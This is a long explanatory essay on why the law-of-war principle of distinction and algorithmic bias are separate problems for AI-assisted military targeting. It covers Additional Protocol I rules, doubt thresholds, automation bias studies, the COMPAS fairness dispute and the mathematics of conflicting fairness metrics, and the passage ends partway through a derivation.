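# Why battlefield distinction and algorithmic bias are different problems for targeting systems

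## What do "distinction" and "algorithmic bias" mean for a targeting system?

The principle of distinction is a basic rule of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires the people who fight to tell lawful targets from civilians and to attack only the lawful targets. Algorithmic bias is a newer idea from a different field. In most policy papers, it means that a computer program treats some groups of people worse than others or makes more mistakes about them. For example, a bank's software might refuse loans to applicants from certain postcodes in a place where postcode correlates with race.

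Distinction and algorithmic bias now arise together in war because armed forces use software that learns from data to find and rank targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly used one such program, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war against Iran to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Israel's forces have used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta combines data from sensors across the battlefield.

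### From sensor to strike

A targeting system may be one program or a chain of them, but the steps follow roughly the same order. A camera, a radar or a phone network supplies data, and software detects something of interest in it, such as a vehicle or a person. The software then classifies what it has found with a label like "rocket launcher" or "member of an armed group". It recommends some of these finds as targets, often in order of priority. A person is supposed to check the recommendation before the strike.

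Much of the trouble starts with classification, because sensors often cannot detect the facts that matter in law, such as membership of an armed group. The software instead uses proxies, observable features that stand in for those facts, such as carrying a rifle, moving in a group or using a prepaid phone card. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put cases of this sort to an expert workshop in February 2025. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* notes that civilians can show the same features. In some communities they routinely use prepaid phones, and men carry weapons to hunt or to celebrate.

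Real operations are less orderly than this five-step account. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the targeting cycle into four phases (setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission, assessing the result) and note that the phases loop back and overlap. Software can be used in several of them. It may put a person on a target list because their daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. Another program, reportedly an Israeli one named "Where's Daddy?", alerts its operators when the phone of an already chosen target reaches a given location.

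Decision-support software leaves the targeting decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. It need not involve AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines the term broadly enough to include landmines.

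If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. One machine can be both. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target it has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which it engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun take this to mean that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon or as decision support can depend on how a force configures and commands it, as well as on what the system is.

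### A duty owed to each civilian

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Attackers owe this duty to all civilians, whatever group they belong to. The rule appears in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and in customary law, which binds every party to a conflict.

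The duty of distinction falls on people. The ICRC holds that machines may carry out some of the technical tasks, but human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. A classifier therefore cannot comply with the law or break it, but an officer can break it by relying on an inaccurate classifier. The ICRC also holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must assess beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period of its activity.

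IHL also prohibits "adverse distinction", which is separate from the principle of distinction. It concerns discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and lawyers dispute whether the prohibition applies to attacks.

### Four uses of the word "bias"

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the term its broadest meaning, defining bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. Anyone who calls a system biased must therefore say by what standard, because the same system can deviate from one and meet another. A self-driving car that learned to drive only in Pittsburgh might show no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh but a great deal relative to the United States.

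Danks and London give the example of an autonomous weapon with an added module that prevents it from firing at perceived enemy combatants near a UNESCO-protected historical site. The weapon is statistically biased compared with a neutral algorithm, because it holds fire on people it would otherwise have engaged. It is not biased by the moral norm that the module serves, and Danks and London regard the change as a good one. Holding fire on a combatant does not breach the rule of distinction either. The example is clear-cut because the module only ever makes the weapon more restrained. A module that made it readier to fire would need to be judged separately.

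The standards can also conflict. A program may predict better when it uses information the law forbids it to use, such as race in a loan decision. Using that information then deviates from the legal standard, but leaving it out deviates from the statistical one. Danks and London conclude that in such cases no system is unbiased by every standard, and that someone has to choose which standard to follow.

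Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, reasonably object that a definition this wide would make any crime a "bias", since a crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and likewise an athlete's failed tryout. They would keep the word for breaches of some expected symmetry, and they sort most AI biases into errors in representing the world, unequal treatment of groups, and departures from an ideal way of reasoning. Most importantly for targeting, they observe that a system can be biased in one of these ways without being biased in the others.

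Errors in representing the world correspond to what statisticians usually mean by bias, which is a systematic deviation of the output from the truth, whether or not it differs between groups of people. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives military examples. A weapon's perception may degrade merely because the soil where it is used differs from the soil in its training data. A weapon that works well on open terrain may behave quite differently in a crowded city. A sensor that misreads soil could regularly get civilians killed, even though the error has nothing to do with their ethnicity.

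Group bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or in the errors it makes about them. SIPRI gives the example of a decision-support system that recognises light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones because of gaps in its training data. Researchers measure these differences with fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare outputs or errors between groups. A difference in outcomes alone does not prove that anything is wrong. UNIDIR describes an employer whose software hires warehouse staff by their ability to lift 40 kilograms. The software may well hire more men than women, but it is presumably not morally biased if the job requires that lifting. This reasoning applies only partly to war. Juliette François-Blouin writes in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that most fighters are men, but a system that treats men of military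 age as fighters for that reason erodes the protection of every young civilian man in the area.

The last faults are those of human judgement, which would remain even if the software were perfect. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Kahn and colleagues measured it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice that the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

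On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the algorithm was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Both groups also did not follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though that figure includes people who were simply confident in their first answer.

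The exact rates probably will not carry over from cadets identifying aircraft in a survey to officers in an operations room. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite may matter more here. It found that people over-trust automation more often when it is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the model therefore does not cure automation bias and may make it worse.

People can also misread a correct output. UNIDIR imagines a weapon that fires on any ship crossing a certain line. Its commander believes it tells friendly ships from hostile ones, but it will fire on friendly ships that cross the line and ignore hostile ones that wait just outside it. This looks like bias to the commander, although the weapon is working as designed.

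### Counting the errors

A few statistical terms help separate the kinds of mistakes a targeting system can make. The table sorts everything the system assesses by what it actually is and how the system classifies it.

| | Really a lawful target | Really a civilian or civilian object |
|---|---|---|
| **System marks it as a lawful target** | Correct | False positive |
| **System does not mark it** | False negative | Correct, but a *missed civilian* if the system fails to detect a person near a target |

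A false positive can lead to an attack on a civilian. A false negative misses a lawful target, which may seriously harm the attacker, but SIPRI leaves such errors out of its analysis on the ground that they pose no humanitarian risk. It does so even when the errors depend on group membership, as when a weapon trained only on images of male combatants fails to identify female ones.

A missed civilian is easy to overlook because they are counted as a correct result in the table, since the system never proposed to attack them. But if the system also fails to detect them beside somebody it did propose to attack, the people planning the strike will underestimate the harm. SIPRI mentions people in wheelchairs who are missing from the training images, and communities with little phone access where the software infers the presence of civilians from phone activity. These errors bear less on distinction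 than on the rules that forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive and require attackers to take feasible steps to reduce that harm.

Precision is the share of those marked as lawful targets who really are, so it concerns only the top row of the table. The base rate is the share of the whole population that belongs to the class sought, for example the share of observed people who are fighters. Precision depends on the base rate. If an army moves an unchanged system from a front line, where nearly everyone in view is a soldier, to a town where hardly anyone is, the system's precision will fall even if it is no worse at telling soldiers from civilians.

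Nothing in the table refers to sex, race or religion. An analyst looking for group bias has to fill in a separate table for each group and compare the results.

### Two definitions of bias in military AI

Writers on military AI have not settled on one of these meanings. *The issue of bias* (Colijn and Podar, 2024), a white paper for the advocacy group Encode Justice, defines bias as "any type of flaw in an algorithmic system" that makes an estimate differ from the true value. SIPRI uses the word only for a system that systemically and unfairly favours or disfavours particular people or groups, without anyone having intended it to.

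A targeting system might mark a hospital as a barracks. Colijn and Podar list the misclassification of hospitals as bias, whatever the cause. Under SIPRI's definition, the cause matters. If smoke interfered with the sensor, the mistake would be an error but not bias. If the developers had trained the system only on hospitals from another part of the world, the experts at SIPRI's workshop would probably have called the mistake bias, since they warned that ignoring regional differences in buildings could embed cultural bias in a system.

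Both definitions have drawbacks. The one in the Encode Justice paper counts every wrong estimate as bias, even random noise, so bias is by definition behind every case in which a system mistakes a civilian for a fighter. SIPRI's definition leaves open whether bias caused the mistake, but it includes unfairness, so people must agree on what is unfair before they can agree on whether a system is biased. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, trace the disagreement to different motives. Those who use the word neutrally mostly want reliable systems, while those who use it as a criticism worry about discrimination of the kind AI has produced in health care and law enforcement. The states that have raised bias in talks on military AI broadly share the worry about discrimination.

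If bias means group bias, as those states use the term, and distinction means a duty that commanders owe to every civilian, the question is whether they are one problem, two separate problems, or two problems that sometimes share a cause.

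## What does the law require before a person or object is attacked?

Most of the written rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty of distinction. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but its core targeting rules bind them anyway. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer by legal scholars on the 2026 war with Iran, explains that those rules generally reflect customary law. Lawyers constantly use two ICRC guides, a commentary on the Protocol and a numbered study of the customary rules. Both carry great weight, but states do not have to accept the ICRC's reading, and the United States sometimes does not.

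### Who and what an attacker may target

Article 48 of the Protocol contains the basic rule of distinction. Articles 50 to 52 define the people and objects to which it applies.

In a war between states, attackers may target members of the enemy's armed forces at any time because of their membership alone, so a soldier asleep in barracks is as lawful a target as one firing a rifle. The exceptions are medical staff, chaplains, and soldiers who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") because they have surrendered, are in enemy hands, or are too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

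Article 52 treats objects in much the same way. Civilian objects are all those that are not military objectives, and there is no agreed list of protected things, according to another Just Security article. An object becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, an apartment block that houses troops by its use, and one that an army is converting into a command post by its purpose, meaning its intended use.

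Both parts of that test depend on the circumstances at the time of the attack. A base that an army left years ago and does not plan to use again is a civilian object. A database entry that reads "military compound" may therefore have been correct when an analyst typed it but wrong by the time of the strike.

### From verification to cancellation

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a staff with a week and three drones must do more to verify a target than a patrol under fire. Attackers must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. If they can choose between targets, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least, and they must give advance warning unless circumstances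 do not permit it.

Proportionality further requires attackers to hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The ICRC presents the rules as successive requirements, all of which an attack must meet. No military advantage, however large, therefore allows an attacker to aim at a civilian who is taking no part in the fighting, although an attack on a lawful target may be legal even if the attacker expects it to kill some civilians nearby.

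These duties continue after someone approves the strike. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* includes the duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it. A commander who approved a strike on good information can still break the law by ignoring a later video feed that shows families in the building. Software that sends approved targets straight to the aircrew, with no way to stop the strike when new information arrives, would make that duty very hard to perform.

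The Protocol also bans indiscriminate attacks, even if the attacker has no wish to hit civilians. Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Disproportionate attacks also count as indiscriminate. An officer who approves a list of targets without looking at the evidence for any of them is probably closer to this kind of breach than to a deliberate attack on civilians.

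### What a reasonable commander could conclude

In the autumn of 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate the far north of Norway because he believed the Soviet army was about to pursue him through it. It did not, but a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he could honestly have concluded from what he knew that military necessity required the destruction. According to Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, lawyers took from the case the rule that courts judge commanders by their assessment of the information reasonably available to them when they acted, not by hindsight.

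An attacker's belief that a target is lawful must be reasonable as well as held in good faith. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this test in *Galić*, a case about the siege of Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant.

What the law requires depends on what the attacker can know. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench with the pilot of a fast jet strafing it. The infantryman can see and hear that an enemy soldier is helpless, so he must hold fire. The pilot usually cannot tell, and the law does not require the impossible. Wood argues that armies still cannot use a weapon's poor sensors as an excuse, because a system's limitations determine where and when a commander may use it.

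An honest mistake is not always a breach. If a commander has made every feasible check, and the evidence reasonably shows that a building is a headquarters, the attack does not become unlawful just because the building turns out to be a school. But after a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, one Just Security analysis argued that a factually wrong classification cannot satisfy the requirement of military necessity, however confident the attacker was. Marta Bo, in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, treats the legal effect of targeting errors as still debated. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, adds that a violation of the law need not be a war crime, so a careless strike can be unlawful even if nobody is prosecuted for it.

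The reasonable-belief standard has more authority behind it, since the Nuremberg and Yugoslavia tribunals and the US manual on the law of war all judge attackers by it. But it applies to how attackers check their information as well as to what they believe, so a commander who sincerely trusts a file that nobody has updated for a decade may fail it. A mistake is also harder to call reasonable when the same mistake has happened many times before. *"Mistakes" in War*, a study of civilian casualties in US counterterrorism operations, concludes that the errors formed a pattern, the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from them.

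An attack that happens to hit an enemy fighter may still be unlawful. Suppose soldiers shoot a man on a road knowing only that he is there, and he turns out to be an enemy fighter. They did not attack a civilian, but they breached a separate duty by making no attempt to verify the target. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, notes that war crimes concerning the decision to attack are almost always defined by conduct. A count of how many of the dead were fighters is therefore evidence of a system's accuracy, but it is not enough to determine whether any of the attacks was lawful.

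### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 sets a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Read literally, the rule for people would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Few military lawyers accept that reading, and those who reject it disagree about what should replace it.

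In the 2015 edition of its *Law of War Manual*, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It reversed that position in July 2023. Under the revised section 5.4.3.2, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. A 2026 Lawfare article about the Minab strike still relies on the 2023 text.

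The same section allows commanders to attack "even if they have some doubt", but they must decide in good faith based on the available information, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other obligations to reduce the risk to civilians.

Critics thought even this went too far. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the presumption could endanger both groups. The older manual had already given one reason, that fighters might exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians. Another critic, in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a series of posts by military lawyers, cites a 2022 US Army legal handbook, which states that the United States had rejected the presumption for civilian objects.

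An earlier US treaty commitment weakens that last point. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point who supports the revision, notes in an Articles of War post that in 1999 the United States joined a treaty on mines with the same rule for objects as the Protocol. The government had told the Senate that this rule was already customary law.

The presumption of civilian status matters most when the commander knows nothing about a person. Once there is some evidence either way, both camps mostly ask whether the commander's conclusion was reasonable. The presumption still matters for software that must label everyone it detects as either a fighter or a civilian, because under it, people about whom there is no information should be labeled civilians.

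States have described the required certainty in different terms. US forces in Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty" that a target was lawful, US counterterrorism policy has demanded "near certainty", and the British manual refers to "substantial doubt". Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that no single threshold can work because the acceptable level of doubt depends on the circumstances. An attacker may accept more doubt when the target would be more valuable, and less when a mistake would cause more harm. The ICRC's guidance likewise tells attackers to consider the intelligence they have, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a wrong decision would cause to their own forces or to protected people.

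Schmitt would discount a target's value for uncertainty about whether the identification is right, whether the weapon will work, and whether destroying the target will have the desired effect. In an invented example, a commander is 80 per cent sure that a house is a command post, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, and there is a 50 per cent chance that destroying it would disrupt the enemy's next attack. The expected military value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36 per cent of what the commander would gain if everything went as hoped. But there is also a 20 per cent chance that the house is only a home. If ten people live there and would all die if the bomb destroyed it, the expected number of civilian deaths from misidentification is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10, or 1.8.

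Schmitt does not expect officers to do this calculation, and says that well-trained ones weigh these factors intuitively. The problem with this method is that the risk falls on people who may have nothing to do with the war. If the supposed command post is actually a home, the importance of a command post is no reason to bomb the people in it. Defenders can reply that a strict rule against all doubt would make most attacks impossible, and that states have never fought by one. That is a good argument for tolerating some doubt, but a weaker one for tolerating more when the target is more valuable.

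### Why status is hard to see

In a war between regular armies, uniforms largely distinguish soldiers from civilians. The Protocol requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack or prepare to attack, or at least to carry their arms openly. Many fighters ignore this rule, and the signs are ambiguous even when nobody intends to deceive. Wood points out that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults because they were short of military ones. In a civil war, civilians may carry the same rifles as fighters to protect themselves.

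A person in uniform is not always a lawful target either, since they may be surrendering or badly wounded. Surrender is relatively easy to recognise because the law requires a soldier to express the intention clearly, for instance by laying down arms and raising both hands. Wood argues that machines can recognise such gestures and mentions South Korean sentry guns that were reportedly built to do so. Wounds are harder to judge, because a soldier who has lost a leg and goes on shooting is a lawful target, while one who has merely fainted is not. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, so an attacker who misses plain signs is not excused.

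Civilians who take part in hostilities present the greatest difficulty. The ICRC's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance* sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that are protected from attack. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side to the detriment of the other. That purpose is judged from the act itself, not from the person's state of mind. According to the Just Security primer, someone who relays target information, acts as a lookout during an operation or carries weapons to fighters at the front is taking a direct part, while someone who works in a munitions factory or supports the war politically is not.

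The act often looks innocent. A lookout with a phone looks like anyone else with a phone. Schmitt imagines a man beside a road with digging tools, who may be about to bury a bomb or may be a farmer on his way to work. An image of him fits both equally well. The difference lies in purpose and context, which an analyst must infer from things like where the man came from and whom he has met.

### The cook in the camp

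Armed groups raise the further question of who counts as a member. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's guidance with the US manual. Under the guidance, people lose civilian status if they take on a "continuous combat function" in an organised armed group, meaning a lasting role of taking a direct part in hostilities. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists have no such function unless they also fight, so they remain civilians, whom an enemy may attack only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

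The US takes a broader view, under which anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group is a lawful target, whatever their job in it. Commanders may infer membership from signs such as following the group's orders, using its safe houses or travelling on its secret routes. These signs are proxies, like the features a classifier uses.

A man lives in an armed group's camp, cooks for the group and obeys its commander, but he has never fought and nobody expects him to. The ICRC's guidance treats him as a civilian, but under the US view he is a member of the group, and its enemies may attack him at any time, even when he is asleep.

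Supporters of the US view argue that since a cook in a national army is a lawful target, it would be odd for the law to protect a cook in a rebel force. The ICRC's position rests more on the risk of error. An army's cook wears a uniform and appears on a payroll, but it is often unclear who belongs to an armed group, and a loose test of membership could include the relatives and neighbours who bring it food. The dispute remains open, and no improvement to targeting software could resolve it. A program that marks the rebel cook as a lawful target is correct under the US view but has produced a false positive under the ICRC's guidance.

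A similar dispute concerns people who fight repeatedly and go home in between. Under the guidance, they regain protection after each act unless they have taken on a continuous combat function. The US manual rejects this as a "revolving door" of protection. How long participation lasts therefore depends on whose law the attacker is applying, even if everyone agrees on what the person did.

### Weapons and the uses people make of them

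Wood argues that the principle of distinction governs attacks and the people who carry them out. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a child, and the law requires the person holding it to do so and to use it only where that is possible. Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that these weapons cannot satisfy the principle because they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, which Wood considers a misunderstanding of the rule.

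To test this, Wood imagines an enemy command centre next to an office block in a city. Five to ten civilians work in the command centre as cleaners and secretaries. The target is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone would kill all the soldiers, and would also kill perhaps three to five of the civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker knows all this beforehand.

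Wood argues that the attacker has the same target, the command centre, whether using the bomb or the drone, and can direct the drone at it more tightly. This answers the objection that the drone seems to violate distinction because it picks out civilians and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood adds that the drone cannot itself commit an attack, because it is not an agent and everything it does after launch carries out a process that a person started. Since the drone would kill fewer people, Wood concludes that the duty to minimise harm would normally require the attacker to use it.

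The argument succeeds against the general claim that autonomous weapons breach distinction by their nature. The Protocol bans weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but a drone confined to one building can be. The example is less convincing about what happens inside the building, because it treats the whole command centre as a single target and the drone's entire mission as a single attack. If each engagement counts as an attack, the cleaner with the mop is the person under attack, and the duty to verify applies to her individually.

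The ICRC holds that whoever activates such a weapon must assess whether every strike it might make would be lawful, which makes her death harder to justify legally. The example also assumes that the attacker knows how often the drone will be wrong, but that error rate may be unknown if the software learned from data gathered elsewhere.

Wood makes a more cautious proposal for conflicts where fighters dress like civilians. A machine could treat everyone as a civilian until it detected someone who was armed and, for example, aiming at friendly forces or protected people. Such a weapon would miss many lawful targets, including the lookout with the phone. But it would respond to conduct it could observe, whereas a system that lists suspected members must infer a status it cannot observe.

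### One attack at a time

The law requires verification for each attack. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) applies this requirement to strikes recommended by AI systems. A system's past record is useful evidence about its next recommendation, but being right about the last 95 targets does not allow anyone to skip checking the 96th.

Article 57 also places this duty on particular people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The engineers who trained a classifier usually do neither. Apart from a state's separate obligation to review new weapons, the law of targeting applies to their errors mainly when an officer relies on the faulty output.

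Those officers must establish a person's status (whether they belong to an enemy force) or conduct (what they are doing). Sex, age, ethnicity and religion do not establish either. In a particular war, these traits may correlate with membership in an enemy force, which is how they can become proxies in a classifier. But a commander who has established only that somebody is a man of 25 from a certain district has no legal ground for attacking him.

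Articles 48 to 57 do not require the attacker to compare groups. If an officer shells villages of two ethnic groups without verifying anything and kills civilians in both at the same rate, every attack is unlawful, and equal treatment is no defence. These articles alone would not make any attack a breach if an officer's mistakes were all reasonable but happened to fall mostly on one group, although separate rules on discrimination may apply.

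### Scores and judgements

One objection to targeting software is that it produces only probabilities. A classifier may give a man a score of 0.9 for membership in an armed group, but the law requires a conclusion about that man. Even an accurate score means only that about nine in ten people with similar data were members. On this view, an officer who attacks because of the score is punishing the man for resembling other people.

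Defenders of targeting software usually reply that human judgement is uncertain too. An analyst who concludes that a man is a fighter has also compared him with others, using partial reports and memory. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) is largely about this problem, and treats cognitive bias as something decision-makers need to understand when they judge whether a target is lawful. The law has never required certainty from people, so it would be strange to reject a machine's output merely because it is a probability. Software also has an advantage, because its developers can measure how often it is wrong, while most analysts could not give their own error rate.

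This answers the general objection, but a score of 0.9 is still not the same as being 90 per cent sure. Like precision, the probability that a score corresponds to depends on the base rate, so a score that was right nine times in ten near a front line may be right far less often in a town.

The score also leaves out factors the law requires the commander to consider, such as whether there is time to look again and who would die if the identification were wrong. Setting the software to recommend everyone above 0.9 would apply the same level of certainty to a gunman at an isolated checkpoint and a man in a crowded market. A commander can reasonably use the score as one piece of evidence if she knows how the system performs on similar people in the same place. Otherwise, she has no sound basis for deciding how much to trust it.

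## What do fairness metrics measure, and why can they not all be met?

Checking a system for group bias means comparing numbers between groups, and researchers disagree about which numbers to compare. The disagreement became famous in 2016 because of software that American courts use to assess defendants.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Judges may use the score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Race is not one of the inputs.

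The American news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. Its reporters searched public records to see who had been arrested again within two years. They counted medium and high scores, those above 4, as flags because the maker's guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in them. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) gives the counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, which give the following figures.

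| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate: share with a flag | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate: share with a flag among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share without a flag among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share with a new arrest among those with a flag | 63% | 59% |

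ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the software was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black defendants who reoffended not to have been flagged.

Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on figures like those in the last row. A flag was about as likely to be right for a black defendant as for a white one, so a judge could read it the same way for both. Other researchers found that each score corresponded to roughly the same rate of new arrests in both groups.

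ProPublica replied that it had allowed for the difference in base rates. In a statistical model that adjusted for criminal history, age, sex and later arrests, black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. ProPublica also claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one, but in its own data 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of black defendants. It had based the claim on the likelihood ratio (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), which shows how far a higher score should raise an estimate of someone's risk. The resulting estimate also depends on the base rate, which was higher for black defendants.

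*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many people with new arrests in its dataset, which inflated the base rates and the precision. The error did not distort the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The main figures on both sides were therefore about right, and the disagreement was over which row of the table a fair program should make equal.

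### Three families of metric

Most metrics that compare groups belong to one of three families, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls independence, separation and sufficiency. In the formulas below, P(x | y) is the probability of x among people for whom y is true, and a and b are two groups.

**Independence** means equal rates of selection:

P(flag | a) = P(flag | b)

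Comparing selection rates matters to someone who wants to know whether a group is getting its share of something. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links this metric to the American "four-fifths rule", under which regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of discrimination. The metric ignores whether each person deserved to be selected, so an employer could satisfy it by hiring the best men and picking the same share of women at random. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

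**Separation** means equal error rates:

P(flag | no new arrest, a) = P(flag | no new arrest, b)

P(flag | new arrest, a) = P(flag | new arrest, b)

ProPublica used this measure, which addresses a wrongly flagged person's concern about whether harmless people in other groups faced the same risk. Computer scientists also call it equalised odds.

**Sufficiency** means that a flag or score has the same meaning in every group:

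P(new arrest | flag, a) = P(new arrest | flag, b)

One fairness metric requires a flag to have equal precision, meaning that the same share of flagged people in each group are correctly flagged. For a score, the outcome rate must be the same in both groups at every value, and statisticians then call the score calibrated. A judge needs calibration because she sees the score and must decide how far to trust it. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score may still have unequal precision above a given cut-off, because the scores above it may be distributed differently in the two groups.

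COMPAS roughly satisfies sufficiency and fails the other two.

Some metrics do not compare group totals. Counterfactual fairness, for example, holds when the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. Checking this requires a theory of what group membership causes, and people may disagree about the theory as much as about the decision.

### Why unequal base rates force a choice

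Chouldechova showed that the COMPAS gap was no accident, using one equation that follows from simple counting. Take N people, of whom a share p have the property the software is looking for. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share it flags among everyone else. Then:

true positives = TPR × p × N

false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N

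If precision is 80 per cent, there are 20 wrong flags for every 80 right ones, and in general the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing the second line by the first and rearranging gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

ProPublica's counts necessarily fit this exactly. For black defendants the three terms are about 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, which multiply to 0.45. For white defendants they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which multiply to 0.23.

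Suppose an engineer rebuilt COMPAS to have the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, say 61 and 63 per cent, its figures for all defendants. Only the first term, which depends solely on the base rate, would still differ. The false positive rate would be 43 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white ones. Most of the gap ProPublica reported would remain, even though a flag would be equally reliable in both groups and the tool would flag the same share of reoffenders in each.

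To close the gap, the engineer would have to let precision or the true positive rate differ between groups instead. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) explains that, with a calibrated score, the court would need a separate cut-off for each group. At some scores it would then detain a white defendant and release a black one, although both were equally likely to be arrested again.

The metrics can all be met only if the groups have equal base rates or the software produces no false positives, which makes the middle term zero for every group.

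Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They wanted a score to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted people who have the property to get the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who lack it. The conflict takes only a little algebra to see. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate p. Let x be the average score of those who have the property and y the average of those who lack it. Then:

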